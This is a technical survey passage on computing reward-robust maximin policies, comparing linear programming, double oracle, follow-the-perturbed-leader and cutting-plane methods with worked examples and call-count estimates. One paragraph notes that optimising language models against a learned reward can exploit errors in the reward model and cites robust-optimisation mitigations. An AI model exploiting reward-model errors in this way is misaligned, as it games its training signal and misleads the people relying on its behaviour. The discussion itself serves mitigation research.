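In the example, w₀ = (1/2, 1/2) has a shortfall of 0, so τ = 25. With η = 3, the most extreme point the oracle can accept is q = 1/30. Averaging this point with w₀ gives q = (25/30 + 3/2)/28 = 1/12, which is on the boundary of P_R. Moving towards w₀ can change the adversary's value by up to twice as much as shrinking does, so the planner must be about twice as accurate for the same c and τ = ε. The repair also works when part of the reward is known, because g remains convex. It doesn't work when ε = 0, because g is then never negative and no w₀ can satisfy the condition.

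### Planners with no known error bound

Deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks to plan, usually comes with no bound on η. An agent can estimate a policy's return by running it many times, but η also depends on the optimal return, which the agent doesn't know. Huang and colleagues' cart-pole experiment used Q-learning, which they note is "not necessarily optimal", so Theorem 6 doesn't cover it.

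Measuring returns precisely enough would also be hard. If the return varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 1, estimating its mean to within 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ takes about 7 × 10¹³ episodes. Errors in the estimated feature totals can also exclude the true reward, because the oracle would then compare the expert with a policy that doesn't exist. Adding slack to ε prevents this, as it does for errors in the expert's feature totals.

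If the feature totals are accurate, a poor planner makes the agent too cautious. In the extreme case, the planner finds only the expert's policy, and the oracle accepts every reward in the box. The agent then learns nothing from the demonstration and prepares for all of those rewards. Its guarantee still covers the true reward, but may be far below the maximin value. The small linear program from the search over rewards can compute a valid guarantee for the agent's mixture, because the recorded policies exist and the recorded inequalities hold throughout P_R. Without a bound on η, the agent can't tell how much a better planner would improve that guarantee.

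## Linear programming, constraint generation and other solvers

An agent that can write down its transition probabilities and its reward set can find a maximin policy by solving one linear program with general-purpose software, without a planner or a separation oracle. Oracles become necessary when this program is too large to solve or the agent can't write it down.

### One linear program for an explicit reward set

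The unknowns are the state-action frequencies d(s,a), which must be non-negative and satisfy the conservation law. For a finite list of candidate rewards w₁, …, w_m, Grand-Clément adds an unknown z and maximises it subject to z ≤ w_i·μ for every i, where μ = Σ d(s,a)φ(s), so all the constraints are linear. McMahan and colleagues had written the same program for cost vectors in 2003, and Park and colleagues derive their method from its dual.

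Listing corners isn't practical for every reward set: the box [−1,1]^25 has 50 inequalities but more than 33 million corners. Grand-Clément notes that duality gives a linear program in this case as well. Let P_R consist of all w with c_j·w ≥ b_j for j = 1, …, m. If non-negative multipliers y_j satisfy Σ_j y_j c_j = μ, then every w in P_R gives

μ·w = Σ_j y_j (c_j·w) ≥ Σ_j y_j b_j

The multipliers therefore prove a guarantee for μ, and by the duality theorem the best multipliers prove the highest guarantee that is true. The adversary's minimisation over w has become a maximisation over y, which the agent can combine with its own maximisation over d:

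maximise Σ_j y_j b_j

subject to Σ_j y_j c_j = Σ_{s,a} d(s,a)φ(s), the conservation law for d, and all y_j and d(s,a) non-negative

In the two-route example, the inequalities are w₁ ≥ 0 and w₂ ≥ 0, with multipliers y₁ and y₂. The equation w₁ + w₂ = 1 has multiplier y₀, which may have either sign. The program maximises y₀ subject to y₁ + y₀ = μ₁ and y₂ + y₀ = μ₂, so y₀ is the smaller of μ₁ and μ₂. Its highest value is again 80.

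Grand-Clément extends this to sets with finitely many curved constraints, for which duality gives a convex program. This program can be harder to solve than the original. Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan (2016) point out in *Online First-Order Framework for Robust Convex Optimization* that a linear program with an ellipsoidal uncertainty set becomes a quadratic program, and quadratic programs scale less well in practice.

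### Replacing 10^60 expert constraints with 401

The set defined by a nearly optimal expert has one inequality per policy, but duality makes it small as well. The expert's constraint is μ_E·w + ε ≥ the optimal return under w in the expert's environment. Let P_E and p_E be the transition probabilities and the starting distribution there. Introduce an unknown number u(s) for every state, with

u(s) ≥ w·φ(s) + γ Σ_{s′} P_E(s′|s,a) u(s′) for every s and a

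Applying this inequality repeatedly along any policy shows that u(s) is at least the policy's return from s. The optimal returns themselves also satisfy the inequalities, so the lowest possible value of Σ_s p_E(s)u(s) is the optimal return. Hence w belongs to P_R exactly when some u satisfies these inequalities and

Σ_s p_E(s)u(s) ≤ μ_E·w + ε

For a 10×10 grid with four actions, 401 inequalities and 100 extra unknowns replace the original 10^60 inequalities.

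The agent can use the same trick for its own optimal return. By the minimax theorem, the maximin value is the lowest optimal return over all w in P_R, so it is the solution of

minimise Σ_s p₀(s)v(s)

subject to

- v(s) ≥ w·φ(s) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) v(s′) for every s and a in the agent's environment
- the inequalities for u in the expert's environment
- Σ_s p_E(s)u(s) ≤ μ_E·w + ε, and −1 ≤ w_j ≤ 1 for every j

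The solver returns the worst weights w and a multiplier for each inequality. The multipliers for the first group of inequalities are the state-action frequencies of a maximin policy.

The other multipliers show how the expert's behaviour supports the guarantee. Take the expert who drives route A with tolerance 25. Always taking A guarantees 63.3, which one can prove by splitting its feature totals:

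(100, 60) = ⅔·(30, −30) + 80·(1, 1)

The vector (30, −30) is the expert's totals minus route B's, so the expert constraint implies that this vector earns at least −25. The weights add up to 1, so the second part earns exactly 80. The two parts together therefore earn at least 80 − ⅔·25 ≈ 63.3.

The linear program is small for the grids in Huang and colleagues' test, which used a 10×10 map for the expert and a 50×50 map for the agent. With four actions and five terrain types, it has 2,500 + 100 + 5 = 2,605 unknowns and 10,000 + 400 + 1 = 10,401 inequalities, plus ten limits on the weights. Most of the inequalities involve only a few unknowns.

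The program also avoids several difficulties of the oracle methods. The reward set may be flat, so the designer can require the weights to add up to 1, and the tolerance may be zero. A known part of the reward adds a constant to the right-hand sides, and each further expert adds another block of unknowns u with its inequalities.

An agent therefore needs oracles in three cases. Its state space may be too large to list, as with continuous positions and speeds. Its planner may be available only as a black box, such as a route finder or a learning algorithm that interacts with a simulator. Or the agent may only be able to test whether individual rewards belong to the reward set, for instance because the expert's environment is a simulator.

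### Generating policies one at a time

McMahan and colleagues were interested in problems for which the linear program exists but is slow. Their single-oracle algorithm solves a small linear program repeatedly and uses a planner to enlarge it. It is an application of Benders' decomposition, a method from 1962 for splitting large linear programs. In terms of rewards instead of costs, it works as follows:

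1. Choose some reward weights w in P_R, run the planner on them and record the feature totals of its policy.
2. Find the weights in P_R under which the best recorded policy earns least. This is a linear program with one inequality per recorded policy.
3. Run the planner on these weights. If it returns a policy that is already on the list, stop. Otherwise record the new policy and go back to step 2.

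As in the exact algorithm's search over rewards, the small program's value is a lower bound on the maximin value and each planner call gives an upper bound, so the agent can stop once the two are close enough. The small program's multipliers are the mixing probabilities.

On the two routes, with w = (q, 1−q) and reward 1 as the starting point, the algorithm needs three planner calls:

| Planner call | Query | Route | Upper limit | Worst q for the recorded routes | Lower limit |
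|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | q = 1 | A | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| 2 | q = 0 | B | 90 | 1/2 | 80 |
| 3 | q = 1/2 | A or B | 80 | – | 80 |

The third call returns a route that is already on the list, and the multipliers are 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B.

*Robust Planning in Domains with Stochastic Outcomes, Adversaries, and Partial Observability* (McMahan, 2006) emphasises that the size of the small program doesn't depend on the number of states or actions. The algorithm terminates because there are finitely many deterministic policies, but its worst-case running time is exponential.

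The original algorithm assumes a finite list of cost vectors, but a separation oracle for P_R can replace the list. The small program then uses only the inequalities that the oracle has returned so far. Suppose an expert drives route A with tolerance 25, and the agent initially knows only that 0 ≤ q ≤ 1. After the first planner call, the small program returns q = 0, which the oracle rejects with the inequality q ≥ 1/12. The program then returns q = 1/12, which the oracle accepts. The planner returns B, and the program moves to q = 1/2, where a third planner call confirms the value of 80.

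This is essentially the same search over rewards, but it queries the worst weights found so far instead of the centre of an ellipsoid. McMahan notes that the cuts could also be used in the ellipsoid method or an analytic-centre method. A query at a centre always removes a fixed share of the volume, whereas one at an extreme point may remove very little. However, the single-oracle algorithm can stop as soon as it has found the few policies that matter.

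The agent can also generate rewards instead of policies. Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan describe such a method, by Mutapcic and Boyd, for general robust optimisation. It solves the problem for a short list of scenarios, finds the worst scenario for that solution, adds it to the list and repeats. The number of rounds can be exponential in the dimension, but the computational results were impressive. In planning, each round requires a policy that maximises the lowest return across the listed rewards. An ordinary planner can't find such a policy, so the method suits an agent that can solve its own MDP as a linear program but has only an oracle for P_R.

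### Best responses for both players

The single-oracle algorithm becomes impractical when the adversary has too many options to list. In McMahan and colleagues' surveillance problem, an adversary who places two sensors among 100 possible positions has 4,950 cost vectors. Their double-oracle algorithm keeps a short list of strategies for each player. In each iteration, it solves the matrix game between the two lists, finds the robot's best policy against the adversary's mixture and the adversary's best cost vector against the robot's mixture, and adds both to the lists. The algorithm stops when neither best response improves on the value of that game.

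They tested both algorithms on a map of a university hall with obstacles for robot laser tag. The robot could move in 16 directions, and Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm served as the planner. For comparison, they solved the full linear program with CPLEX, a commercial solver:

| Grid | Cost vectors | Full linear program | Double oracle | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54×45 | 32 | 56.8 s | 1.9 s | 15 |
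| 54×45 | 328 | 104.2 s | 8.4 s | 47 |
| 94×79 | 136 | 2,835.4 s | 10.5 s | 30 |
| 135×113 | 32 | 1,266.0 s | 10.2 s | 14 |
| 135×113 | 92 | 8,713.0 s | 18.3 s | 30 |
| 269×226 | 16 | not tried | 39.8 s | 17 |
| 269×226 | 32 | not tried | 41.1 s | 15 |

The largest speed-up, by a factor of 476, overstates double oracle's advantage. The computer had a 1 GHz processor and 512 MB of memory, and McMahan and colleagues attribute part of the difference on the three middle problems to CPLEX running low on memory. On the two smallest problems, double oracle was 30 and 12 times as fast. These times exclude the overhead of calling CPLEX from the double-oracle program. The robot's moves were also deterministic, which made planning easy. Planner calls still took at least 90 percent of the running time, so a slower planner would have reduced the advantage considerably.

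The smallest grid has 2,430 cells, almost as many as a 50×50 map, and four times as many actions per cell as the example above. CPLEX solved its linear program in less than a minute on 2003 hardware. A gridworld of the size Huang and colleagues used is therefore small enough to solve directly by linear programming.

Double oracle was faster than the single-oracle algorithm on all seven problems, especially on those with many cost vectors. McMahan and colleagues attribute this to the memory that cost vectors require. On the largest grid, a cost vector has an entry for each of almost a million state-action pairs, and 32 of them take up about 236 MB. In Huang and colleagues' setting, rewards are linear in features and can be stored as k numbers, so this advantage largely disappears. Double oracle also has to minimise over P_R in every iteration, as the adversary in FPL does, which can take many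 queries to an expert oracle.

Both lists grow with every iteration, and McMahan warns in his thesis that the memory required can be exponential in the size of the problem. In a simplified poker game, one strategy took up about 7 MB. His improved version keeps the lists at a constant length by merging rarely used strategies into a weighted average. If progress becomes too slow, it can gradually switch to fictitious play, which guarantees convergence.

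*Optimal Mixed Strategies for Cost-Adversarial Planning Games* (Horčík, Torralba and colleagues, 2022) later combined double oracle with general-purpose classical planners, which find the cheapest action sequence from a symbolic description of a task. The adversary controls the action costs and may have goals of its own. The paper shows that every such game has an associated zero-sum game whose solution gives the planning agent's best mixed strategy.

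### How slow double oracle can be

In practice, double oracle often needs only tens or hundreds of iterations, even in games with far too many states to list. Zhang and Sandholm (2024) prove in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* that it can take exponentially many. In their main example, two players each pick a whole number from 0 to n−1. The player with the higher number wins 1 point, or 2 if it is higher by exactly one. Both players should pick n−1. But if the lists contain numbers only up to 20, the best response is never higher than 21, because a larger number would lose the bonus for winning by one. The highest number on the lists therefore rises by at most one per iteration.

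The players can write their numbers in binary and choose one digit at a time without seeing each other's digits. A game with on the order of b states can then represent the choice among n = 2^b numbers. From random starting strategies, double oracle takes on the order of 2^b iterations on average, even though the solution has only one strategy for each player.

This result covers partially observable games and doesn't depend on how the algorithm breaks ties. When the players see the full state, Zhang and Sandholm's bound for approximate solutions assumes that the algorithm chooses the least helpful of equally good responses. For zero-sum games in which the states form a tree, the bound also assumes that the starting strategies and the solutions of the small games are unhelpful.

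A planning problem needs at least n−2 features to contain the number game. With k features, the planning problem's payoffs have the form w·μ, where w and μ are k-dimensional vectors, so its payoff matrix has rank at most k. Subtracting neighbouring rows of the number game's matrix shows that the game's rank is at least n−2. With n−2 features, the game would force double oracle to run for a number of iterations roughly proportional to the number of features. Other reward sets could still make double oracle slow, and the known worst-case guarantees are weak.

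Recent papers haven't closed this gap. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) studies a generalisation of double oracle and describes bounding the number of iterations in general games as challenging. *CAP-DO* (2026) starts double oracle from strategies that a learned model proposes based on related games. Its bound on iterations is the number of strategies not yet on the lists, so good proposals may save many iterations in practice but hardly change the guarantee for a game with 10^60 policies.

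Another approach combines double oracle with online learning. It runs multiplicative weights over only the few policies that a planner has found so far, because multiplicative weights can't handle 10^60 policies. Online Double Oracle (Dinh et al., 2022) has an error of order √(N ln N/T) after T rounds, where N is the length of the longer of the two players' strategy lists. It resets all weights to equal values whenever it adds a strategy. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) instead gives each new strategy the weight it would have accumulated if it had been on the list from the start. This weight is easy to compute because the payoff is linear, so after t rounds a policy's total payoff would have been t times its payoff against the opponent's average strategy.

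Suppose two old policies have weights 2 and 1, and a new policy's reconstructed weight is 3. The method then plays them with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, whereas a reset would give each a probability of 1/3. Keeping the old weights lowers the error to order √(N/T), provided the total penalty for adding strategies grows at most linearly with N. Wang and colleagues support this condition with measurements but don't prove that it always holds. Their bound compares the result only with strategies on the lists, so an agent still needs a planner call to check for a better policy.

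### Reward sets with a closed-form worst case

For some reward sets, a formula gives the worst reward, and no search over P_R is necessary. Gadot and colleagues start from an estimated reward R₀(s,a) and allow every reward within distance ρ of it. They measure distance with the norm ‖x‖_p = (Σ_i |x_i|^p)^(1/p) over all state-action pairs. The lowest return of a policy with frequencies d is then

(return under R₀) − ρ‖d‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

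This follows from Hölder's inequality, by which a change r in the reward lowers the return by at most ‖r‖_p‖d‖_q. The adversary reaches this limit by lowering the reward of each state-action pair in proportion to d(s,a)^(q−1).

The agent's best response to the uncertainty depends on p. For p = 2, the adversary lowers rewards most for the state-action pairs the agent visits most, so a robust agent spreads its visits more evenly. For p = 1, the adversary lowers rewards only for the most frequent pairs. For p = ∞, it lowers every reward by ρ. This lowers every policy's return by the same amount, ρ/(1−γ), so the agent can plan for R₀.

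The same argument works for reward weights. If P_R is a ball of radius ρ around an estimate ŵ, the guarantee is ŵ·μ − ρ‖μ‖_q. For an ellipsoid with centre ŵ and shape matrix Σ, it is ŵ·μ − √(μᵀΣμ). In the two-route example, let ŵ = (1/2, 1/2), ρ = 0.2 and p = 2. Both routes earn 80 under ŵ. The guarantee is 56.7 for route A, 57.2 for route B and 57.4 for the mixture with totals (80,80).

The Frank–Wolfe algorithm can maximise such a guarantee using an ordinary planner. For p = 2, the agent computes the worst weights, ŵ − ρμ/‖μ‖₂, for its current totals μ, runs the planner on them and mixes the new policy into the current one. The penalty is smooth away from μ = 0. If every state has exactly one terrain type, the totals stay away from zero, so the error after t planner calls is of order 1/t, compared with 1/√T for FPL. A set defined by an expert is generally not a ball, and enclosing it in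 one would make the agent also guard against rewards that the expert's behaviour rules out.

Gadot and colleagues use policy gradients, which change the action probabilities in small steps in the direction that raises the return. They can't use value iteration with a worst-case reward at each state, because it solves the problem for the smallest rectangular set that contains the ball. The gradient of the guarantee is the ordinary policy gradient under the worst reward for the current policy. For finite p above 1, the method comes within α of the best guarantee after on the order of 1/α steps. The corresponding bound for uncertain transitions is on the order of 1/α⁴ steps.

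They also add their frequency penalty to PPO, a common deep reinforcement learning algorithm, and test it on a hill-climbing car and a simulated four-legged robot. In both tasks, a stretch of positions carries a penalty, and the extent of that stretch changes after training. When the new extent differed greatly from the one used in training, their method outperformed both plain PPO and training on randomly varied rewards, even though the latter had access to several reward functions.

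Similar formulas are used for language models trained on a learned reward, where too much optimisation can exploit errors in the reward model. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) treats the reward as linear in the last layer of the reward model's network and uses an ellipsoid of weights around the learned ones as the reward set. The worst case then has a closed form, which turns the maximin problem into an objective for ordinary gradient ascent.

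*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) replaces the fixed boundary of the reward set with a penalty. Its adversary may choose any reward in a given class, but the penalty is larger for rewards that fit the human preference data badly. The objective compares the policy with a baseline policy, so an unknown constant added to all rewards cancels out. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also trains policies by maximin optimisation and derives a separate algorithm for linear rewards.

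### Gradient steps for both players

Primal-dual methods avoid fully solving either side's optimisation problem at each step. The agent changes its state-action frequencies slightly in the direction of the current reward, the adversary moves its weights slightly against the current feature totals, and both then return to their permitted sets. Grand-Clément recommends such methods for general convex reward sets, provided one can optimise over the set efficiently.

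The current policy can circle the solution without reaching it. In the two-route example, the agent raises its probability p of taking route A whenever q > 1/2, and the adversary lowers q whenever p > 1/3. The pair (p, q) circles (1/3, 1/2), and only its average converges to that point. *ReLOAD* (2023) discusses this problem for constrained MDPs, where the adversary controls the penalties for breaking constraints. An average over many neural networks is awkward to store and use, so a method whose latest policy converges is preferable. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) describes one such method. It is "optimistic", meaning that it uses a prediction of the next gradient, and its error shrinks by a constant factor per step.

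Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan replace the complete solver in Ben-Tal and colleagues' approach with single gradient steps, which take less computation, and prove that the number of iterations needn't increase. In their tests on portfolio problems, gradient steps were faster than complete solvers on large problems but slower on small ones.

Such methods still need a lot of computation to reach high accuracy. *Solving Zero-Sum Games with Fewer Matrix-Vector Products* (2025) cites a lower bound for algorithms that access a game only by multiplying its payoff matrix by mixed strategies. In very large games, they need at least on the order of α^(−2/5) multiplications to reach accuracy α, up to logarithmic factors. The number of queries that cutting-plane methods need grows only logarithmically with 1/α, but it also grows with the dimension.

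For policies with many parameters, the guarantees are often weaker. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* alternates between improving the adversary's parameters and taking a gradient step on the policy. After K steps, the average squared gradient is of order 1/√K, so the method approaches a stationary point, which may not be a maximin policy. The proof assumes that the objective is strongly concave in the adversary's parameters, meaning that it curves downwards in every direction. Reward-robust planning is a special case of the paper's general problem, but the theorem doesn't cover it because its objective is linear in the reward and has no such curvature. A small quadratic penalty on the adversary's weights would add the curvature but slightly change the problem. For small MDPs with known transitions, the paper also describes a version that optimises the state-action frequencies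 directly and converges to a global solution.

*Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) connects these methods with online learning. For agents that maximise average reward per step instead of a discounted sum, it shows how to turn any algorithm with sublinear regret into an optimal robust policy, even when the uncertainty links different states.

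## Planner calls, accuracy and running time compared

One reviewer of Huang and colleagues' paper asked how many planner calls its two algorithms, the ellipsoid method and follow-the-perturbed-leader (FPL), each need. Another doubted that either would scale to many features, since both run the planner repeatedly. The algorithms' step bounds are enough to work out the counts.

### Counting calls for 25 features

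This comparison uses k = 25 features, an accuracy of α = 0.1 and, for FPL, ξ = 0.05, so that its guarantee holds with probability at least 90 percent. The weights lie between −1 and 1, and the feature totals are multiplied by 1 − γ, so returns lie between −25 and 25. For γ = 0.95, an accuracy of 0.1 on this scale equals 2 units of ordinary discounted return.

The cutting-plane methods also depend on the size of the reward set. With the gridworld's ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.95, every weight vector whose absolute values add up to at most 0.025 satisfies the expert's constraints. P_R therefore contains a ball of radius 0.025/√25 = 0.005, and the box around it fits in a ball of radius 5. The optimal return V varies by at most 50, so the ellipsoid search over rewards takes at most

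2·25·26 · ln(5 × 50.1/(0.005 × 0.1)) ≈ 1300 × 13.1 ≈ 17,000

steps. Each step calls the planner once in the expert's environment and at most once in the agent's, which makes 34,000 calls at most.

TTIC's *Lecture 6* (2026), a handout from a course on convex optimisation, splits such bounds into the steps needed to locate the feasible set and the steps needed to reach the desired accuracy. Here, finding P_R inside the starting ball accounts for about 9,000 steps, and reaching an accuracy of 0.1 accounts for 8,000. A designer who starts from a tighter region than the full box can avoid many of the first 9,000.

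If the search queries the centre of gravity instead, the same volume calculation gives 25 × 13.1/0.459 ≈ 715 steps, or about 1,430 calls. Practical methods, such as Jiang and colleagues', have the same growth rate but larger constants.

The nested search has 26 unknowns, and its outer ellipsoid takes up to 18,400 steps. Each step may need another 18,400 planner calls to test whether the feature totals are achievable, or up to 3.4×10⁸ calls in total. If an expert defines P_R, minimising over it in each outer step can add as many as 3.1×10⁸ calls in the expert's environment. These figures use the same logarithm of 13.1 at every level, which favours the nested search. Finding an exact policy would take far more calls. Even if every corner had coordinates with numerators and denominators below 100, the logarithm would rise to about 3,700 and the count to about 3×10¹³.

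For FPL, setting the shortfall in Huang and colleagues' Theorem 2 equal to α and solving for the number of rounds gives

T = (k²(6 + 4√ln(1/ξ))/α)² = (625 × 12.92/0.1)² ≈ 6.5×10⁹

The sharper constants for normalised feature totals reduce this to about 71 million.

The table lists worst-case bounds for this example. Where it gives two call counts, the first is for an explicit reward set and the second is for a set that an expert defines. The memory column doesn't include the policies.

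| Method | Planner calls | Growth in k and α | Planner | Memory | Stopping test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested ellipsoid | 3.4×10⁸ or 6.5×10⁸ | k⁴ log²(1/α) | exact | a few k×k matrices | fixed number of steps |
| Search over rewards, ellipsoid | 17,000 or 34,000 | k² log(1/α) | may be approximate | k×k matrix and all cuts | measured gap |
| Search over rewards, modern cutting planes | 715 or 1,430, times a constant | k log(1/α) | may be approximate | order k² numbers | measured gap |
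| FPL, explicit reward set | 6.5×10⁹ | k⁴/α² | may be approximate | two sums of k numbers | fixed number of rounds, or measured gap |
| FPL, expert-defined reward set | 1.1×10¹⁴ | k⁶ log(1/α)/α² | approximate, with very small error | the same, plus a k×k matrix | the same |
| Double oracle | often tens or hundreds of rounds, but no useful bound | unknown | exact | two growing lists | measured gap |
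| Direct linear program | none | size depends on states and actions | none | the whole transition model | solver's own gap |

Lowering α from 0.1 to 0.01 adds 3,000 steps to the ellipsoid search over rewards, while FPL needs 100 times as many rounds. At a rough accuracy of α = 1 and with an explicit reward set, FPL makes 65 million planner calls, compared with 230 million for the nested search. With the sharper constants, FPL also makes fewer calls than the nested search at α = 0.1, by a factor of about five. In both cases, FPL needs far more calls than the search over rewards.

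FPL's bound looks best when every state has exactly one terrain type, because 160,000 rounds then reduce the main error term to 0.1. The number of rounds needed grows in proportion to k, while the ellipsoid search's step count grows with k². For an explicit reward set with more than a few hundred terrain types, FPL therefore has a lower bound than the ellipsoid search, although modern cutting-plane methods still need fewer calls.

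### Why a fast planner isn't enough

The search over rewards needs only thousands of planner calls for 10^60 policies because the payoff depends on just k numbers. Without that structure, a planner would not be enough. Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, show that even if a learner can find the best of N strategies in hindsight in a single step, it generally needs time of order √N to make its average regret vanish. For 4^100 policies, √N is about 10^30.

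Jiang and colleagues also give a cutting-plane method that searches over both players' choices at once. With n and m variables for the two players, it needs order (n+m) log κ gradient evaluations and returns a pair of choices with a small gap between the upper and lower limits on the game's value. The planning game has only 50 variables, but the search must stay inside both players' sets. The agent has no direct way to test whether feature totals are achievable, so it would have to run the inner search again. The theorem also assumes that both sets contain a ball, but P_F may be flat.

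### Memory

*Quadratic Memory is Necessary for Optimal Query Complexity in Convex Optimization* (Blanchard, Zhang and Jaillet, 2023) proves that finding a feasible point in d dimensions with a separation oracle and at most d^(2−δ) bits of memory takes at least order d^(1+δ) queries, up to logarithmic factors, for any δ between 0 and 1. Cutting memory from order d² to order d therefore raises the minimum number of queries from order d to order d². The ellipsoid method has the larger requirement for both, storing d² numbers and making order d² queries. There is no reason to save memory in 25 dimensions, though, because a 25×25 matrix takes up only 5 kilobytes.

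The policies can take up more space than the cuts. A deterministic policy for 2,500 cells and four actions fits in 625 bytes, so 17,000 of them need about 11 megabytes. Storing one policy for each of FPL's 6.5×10⁹ rounds would take 4 terabytes. An agent with a tabular model can avoid this by keeping a running average of the 10,000 state-action frequencies. Neural network policies have no such simple average, so the number of policies matters much more.

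### FPL with an expert-defined reward set

FPL avoids the test for achievable feature totals, but if an expert defines P_R, the adversary still runs a minimisation in every round, and each query in it calls the planner. At 17,000 queries per minimisation, 6.5×10⁹ rounds take about 1.1×10¹⁴ planner calls. This is an underestimate, because the summed feature totals grow with the number of rounds, and the minimisation needs more digits as they grow.

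A round of FPL thus takes about half as many planner calls as an outer step of the nested search, which performs one such minimisation and one test of comparable length. FPL makes fewer calls in total only if it stops within about 38,000 rounds. After that many rounds, Theorem 2's bound on the shortfall is still 41, while no two returns differ by more than 50. Even with a faster cutting-plane method that uses 715 queries per minimisation, FPL still needs almost 5×10¹² calls under this bound.

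The search over rewards solves only one convex problem over P_R, with an extra planner call whenever it queries a point inside the set, while FPL solves a problem of about the same difficulty in every round.

### What the 2018 timings show

Huang and colleagues report one running time, for a 50×50 grid with 25 features. FPL appeared to converge after 325 rounds, which took 3,324 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer, averaged over 20 trials, or about 10 seconds per round. At that speed, the 6.5×10⁹ rounds from Theorem 2 would take about 2,100 years.

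The run shows that FPL can converge in far fewer iterations than its worst-case bound suggests. It doesn't show how close the resulting policy was to the maximin value, because Huang and colleagues report neither an upper bound on that value nor their convergence criterion. Their other gridworld runs had only five terrain types but lasted 5,000 iterations, so 325 iterations may not be enough in general.

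The timing is also little help in comparing FPL with the exact algorithm, because Huang and colleagues never timed the nested ellipsoid search. Even inside FPL, they replaced the ellipsoid method with the analytic-centre method for minimising over P_R. Their claim that FPL is faster is plausible, but it is based on the structure of the two algorithms, not on a measurement.

The total running time grew roughly with k², whereas value iteration takes almost the same time for any number of features once it has the reward of each cell. Value iteration on 2,500 cells needs a few million simple updates, which should take well under a second in compiled code. So much of each 10-second round probably went into minimising over P_R, unless the planner was slow for other reasons.

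Planner calls also vary in running time. Huang and colleagues found that planning time grew as n^1.5, where n is presumably the number of cells, although the worst case is n². At the measured rate, a call on a 2,500-cell map would take 125 times as long as one on a 100-cell expert map. Grand-Clément notes that the running time of most planning algorithms grows in proportion to 1/(1−γ), so each call takes longer for a more farsighted agent.

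These figures allow a rough estimate of how the search over rewards would have done on the same task. Boyd, Vandenberghe and Skaf (2008), in *Analytic Center Cutting-Plane Method*, run that method for 200 steps on a test function with 20 variables and 100 linear pieces. Boyd, in *Ellipsoid Method*, follows the ellipsoid method for 2,000 steps on a function of the same size. Suppose the gridworld needs similar numbers of steps and the expert's map has 100 cells. With one call on that map as the unit of cost:

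- FPL costs 325 × (125 + 200) ≈ 106,000 units.
- The search over rewards with analytic centres costs 200 × (125 + 1) ≈ 25,000 units.
- The search over rewards with ellipsoids costs 2,000 × (125 + 1) ≈ 252,000 units.

On this estimate, the analytic-centre search would have cut the running time from 55 minutes to about 13, while the ellipsoid method would have raised it to more than two hours. With an explicit reward set, FPL's 325 calls would be much closer to the 200 of the analytic-centre search. The estimate could easily be several times too high or too low, and nobody appears to have run the comparison. The direct linear program for this grid has only about 2,600 unknowns, so it is probably faster than all three.

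### Stopping when the gap is small

A worst-case bound depends only on quantities such as k and T, so an agent that runs for the full number of steps may continue after it has solved an easy problem. The analytic-centre method is an extreme case, because Boyd and colleagues' convergence proof for its basic version gives a bound of order k²/r² steps, which is about 10⁸ for the reward set above. Here r is the radius of a ball inside the target set when the surrounding box has sides of length 1. The agent can instead compute upper and lower limits on the maximin value as it runs, and stop when they differ by at most α.

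For the ellipsoid search, Boyd gives a test that needs no stored cuts. Suppose the planner returns feature totals μ at the centre w of an ellipsoid with matrix A. The worst weights w* lie somewhere in the ellipsoid, and V(w*) is at least μ·w*, so

V(w) − √(μᵀAμ) ≤ maximin value ≤ V(w)

The agent keeps the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit found so far. It compares them to decide when to stop, but it still needs the recorded policies to build its mixture.

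The analytic-centre method provides both the limits and a mixture at almost no extra cost. Let B be the lowest optimal return found so far at a point in P_R. The method keeps the inequalities μ_i·w ≤ B for the recorded policies and c_j·w ≤ d_j for the reward set. The next query w⁺ is the point where the product of the slacks is largest, the slack being the amount by which a point satisfies an inequality. Setting the derivative of the logarithm of this product to zero gives

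Σ_i μ_i/(B − μ_i·w⁺) + Σ_j c_j/(d_j − c_j·w⁺) = 0

Let S be the sum of 1/(B − μ_i·w⁺) over the recorded policies. Dividing the equation by S turns the coefficients of the μ_i into probabilities, and all the coefficients together satisfy the constraints of the small linear program that recovers a mixture from the cuts. The agent can therefore read off a mixture and a valid guarantee v without solving that program. Substituting the coefficients into its objective gives a simple formula for the gap:

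B − v = (number of inequalities)/S

In the earlier example, the expert drives route A with tolerance 25, the weights are (q, 1−q), and two planner calls have returned both routes and B = 81.67. The four inequalities are 60 + 40q ≤ 81.67, 90 − 20q ≤ 81.67, q ≥ 1/12 and q ≤ 1. Their analytic centre is q ≈ 0.480, where the first two slacks are 2.45 and 1.27. Then S = 1/2.45 + 1/1.27 ≈ 1.19, and the gap is 4/S ≈ 3.35. The mixture takes route A with probability 0.34, close to the optimal 1/3, and the formula certifies a guarantee of 78.3. The small linear program certifies 80 from the same cuts, so it is worth solving occasionally. The formula, however, takes only a few additions.

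The test remains valid if the agent discards old inequalities, because dropping one only enlarges the region that the guarantee covers. Boyd and colleagues rank inequalities by their distance from the centre, relative to the shape of the region, and typically keep between 3n and 5n of them, where n is the number of variables. In their 20-variable example, keeping 60 instead of 240 had almost no effect on progress. For 25 features, 75 inequalities would be enough under this rule, so the final mixture would contain at most 75 policies.

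In FPL, each check of the gap takes one planner call and one minimisation over P_R. An agent that checks after rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would make only nine checks in 325 rounds. It would run at most about twice as many rounds as needed, provided the gap stays small once it becomes small.

Double oracle benefits even more from a tolerance above zero. Zhang and Sandholm describe a game where one player picks a string of bits and the other tries to guess it. The number of rounds needed to solve the game exactly grows exponentially with the length of the string, because the optimal strategies mix over all strings. But after 2t rounds, the players are within 1/t of the solution. For 20 bits, an exact answer takes on the order of a million rounds, while an agent that accepts an error of 0.01 can stop after 200.

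All these tests assume that the planner finds the best policy. If it may fall short by η, the agent has to add η to the upper limit.

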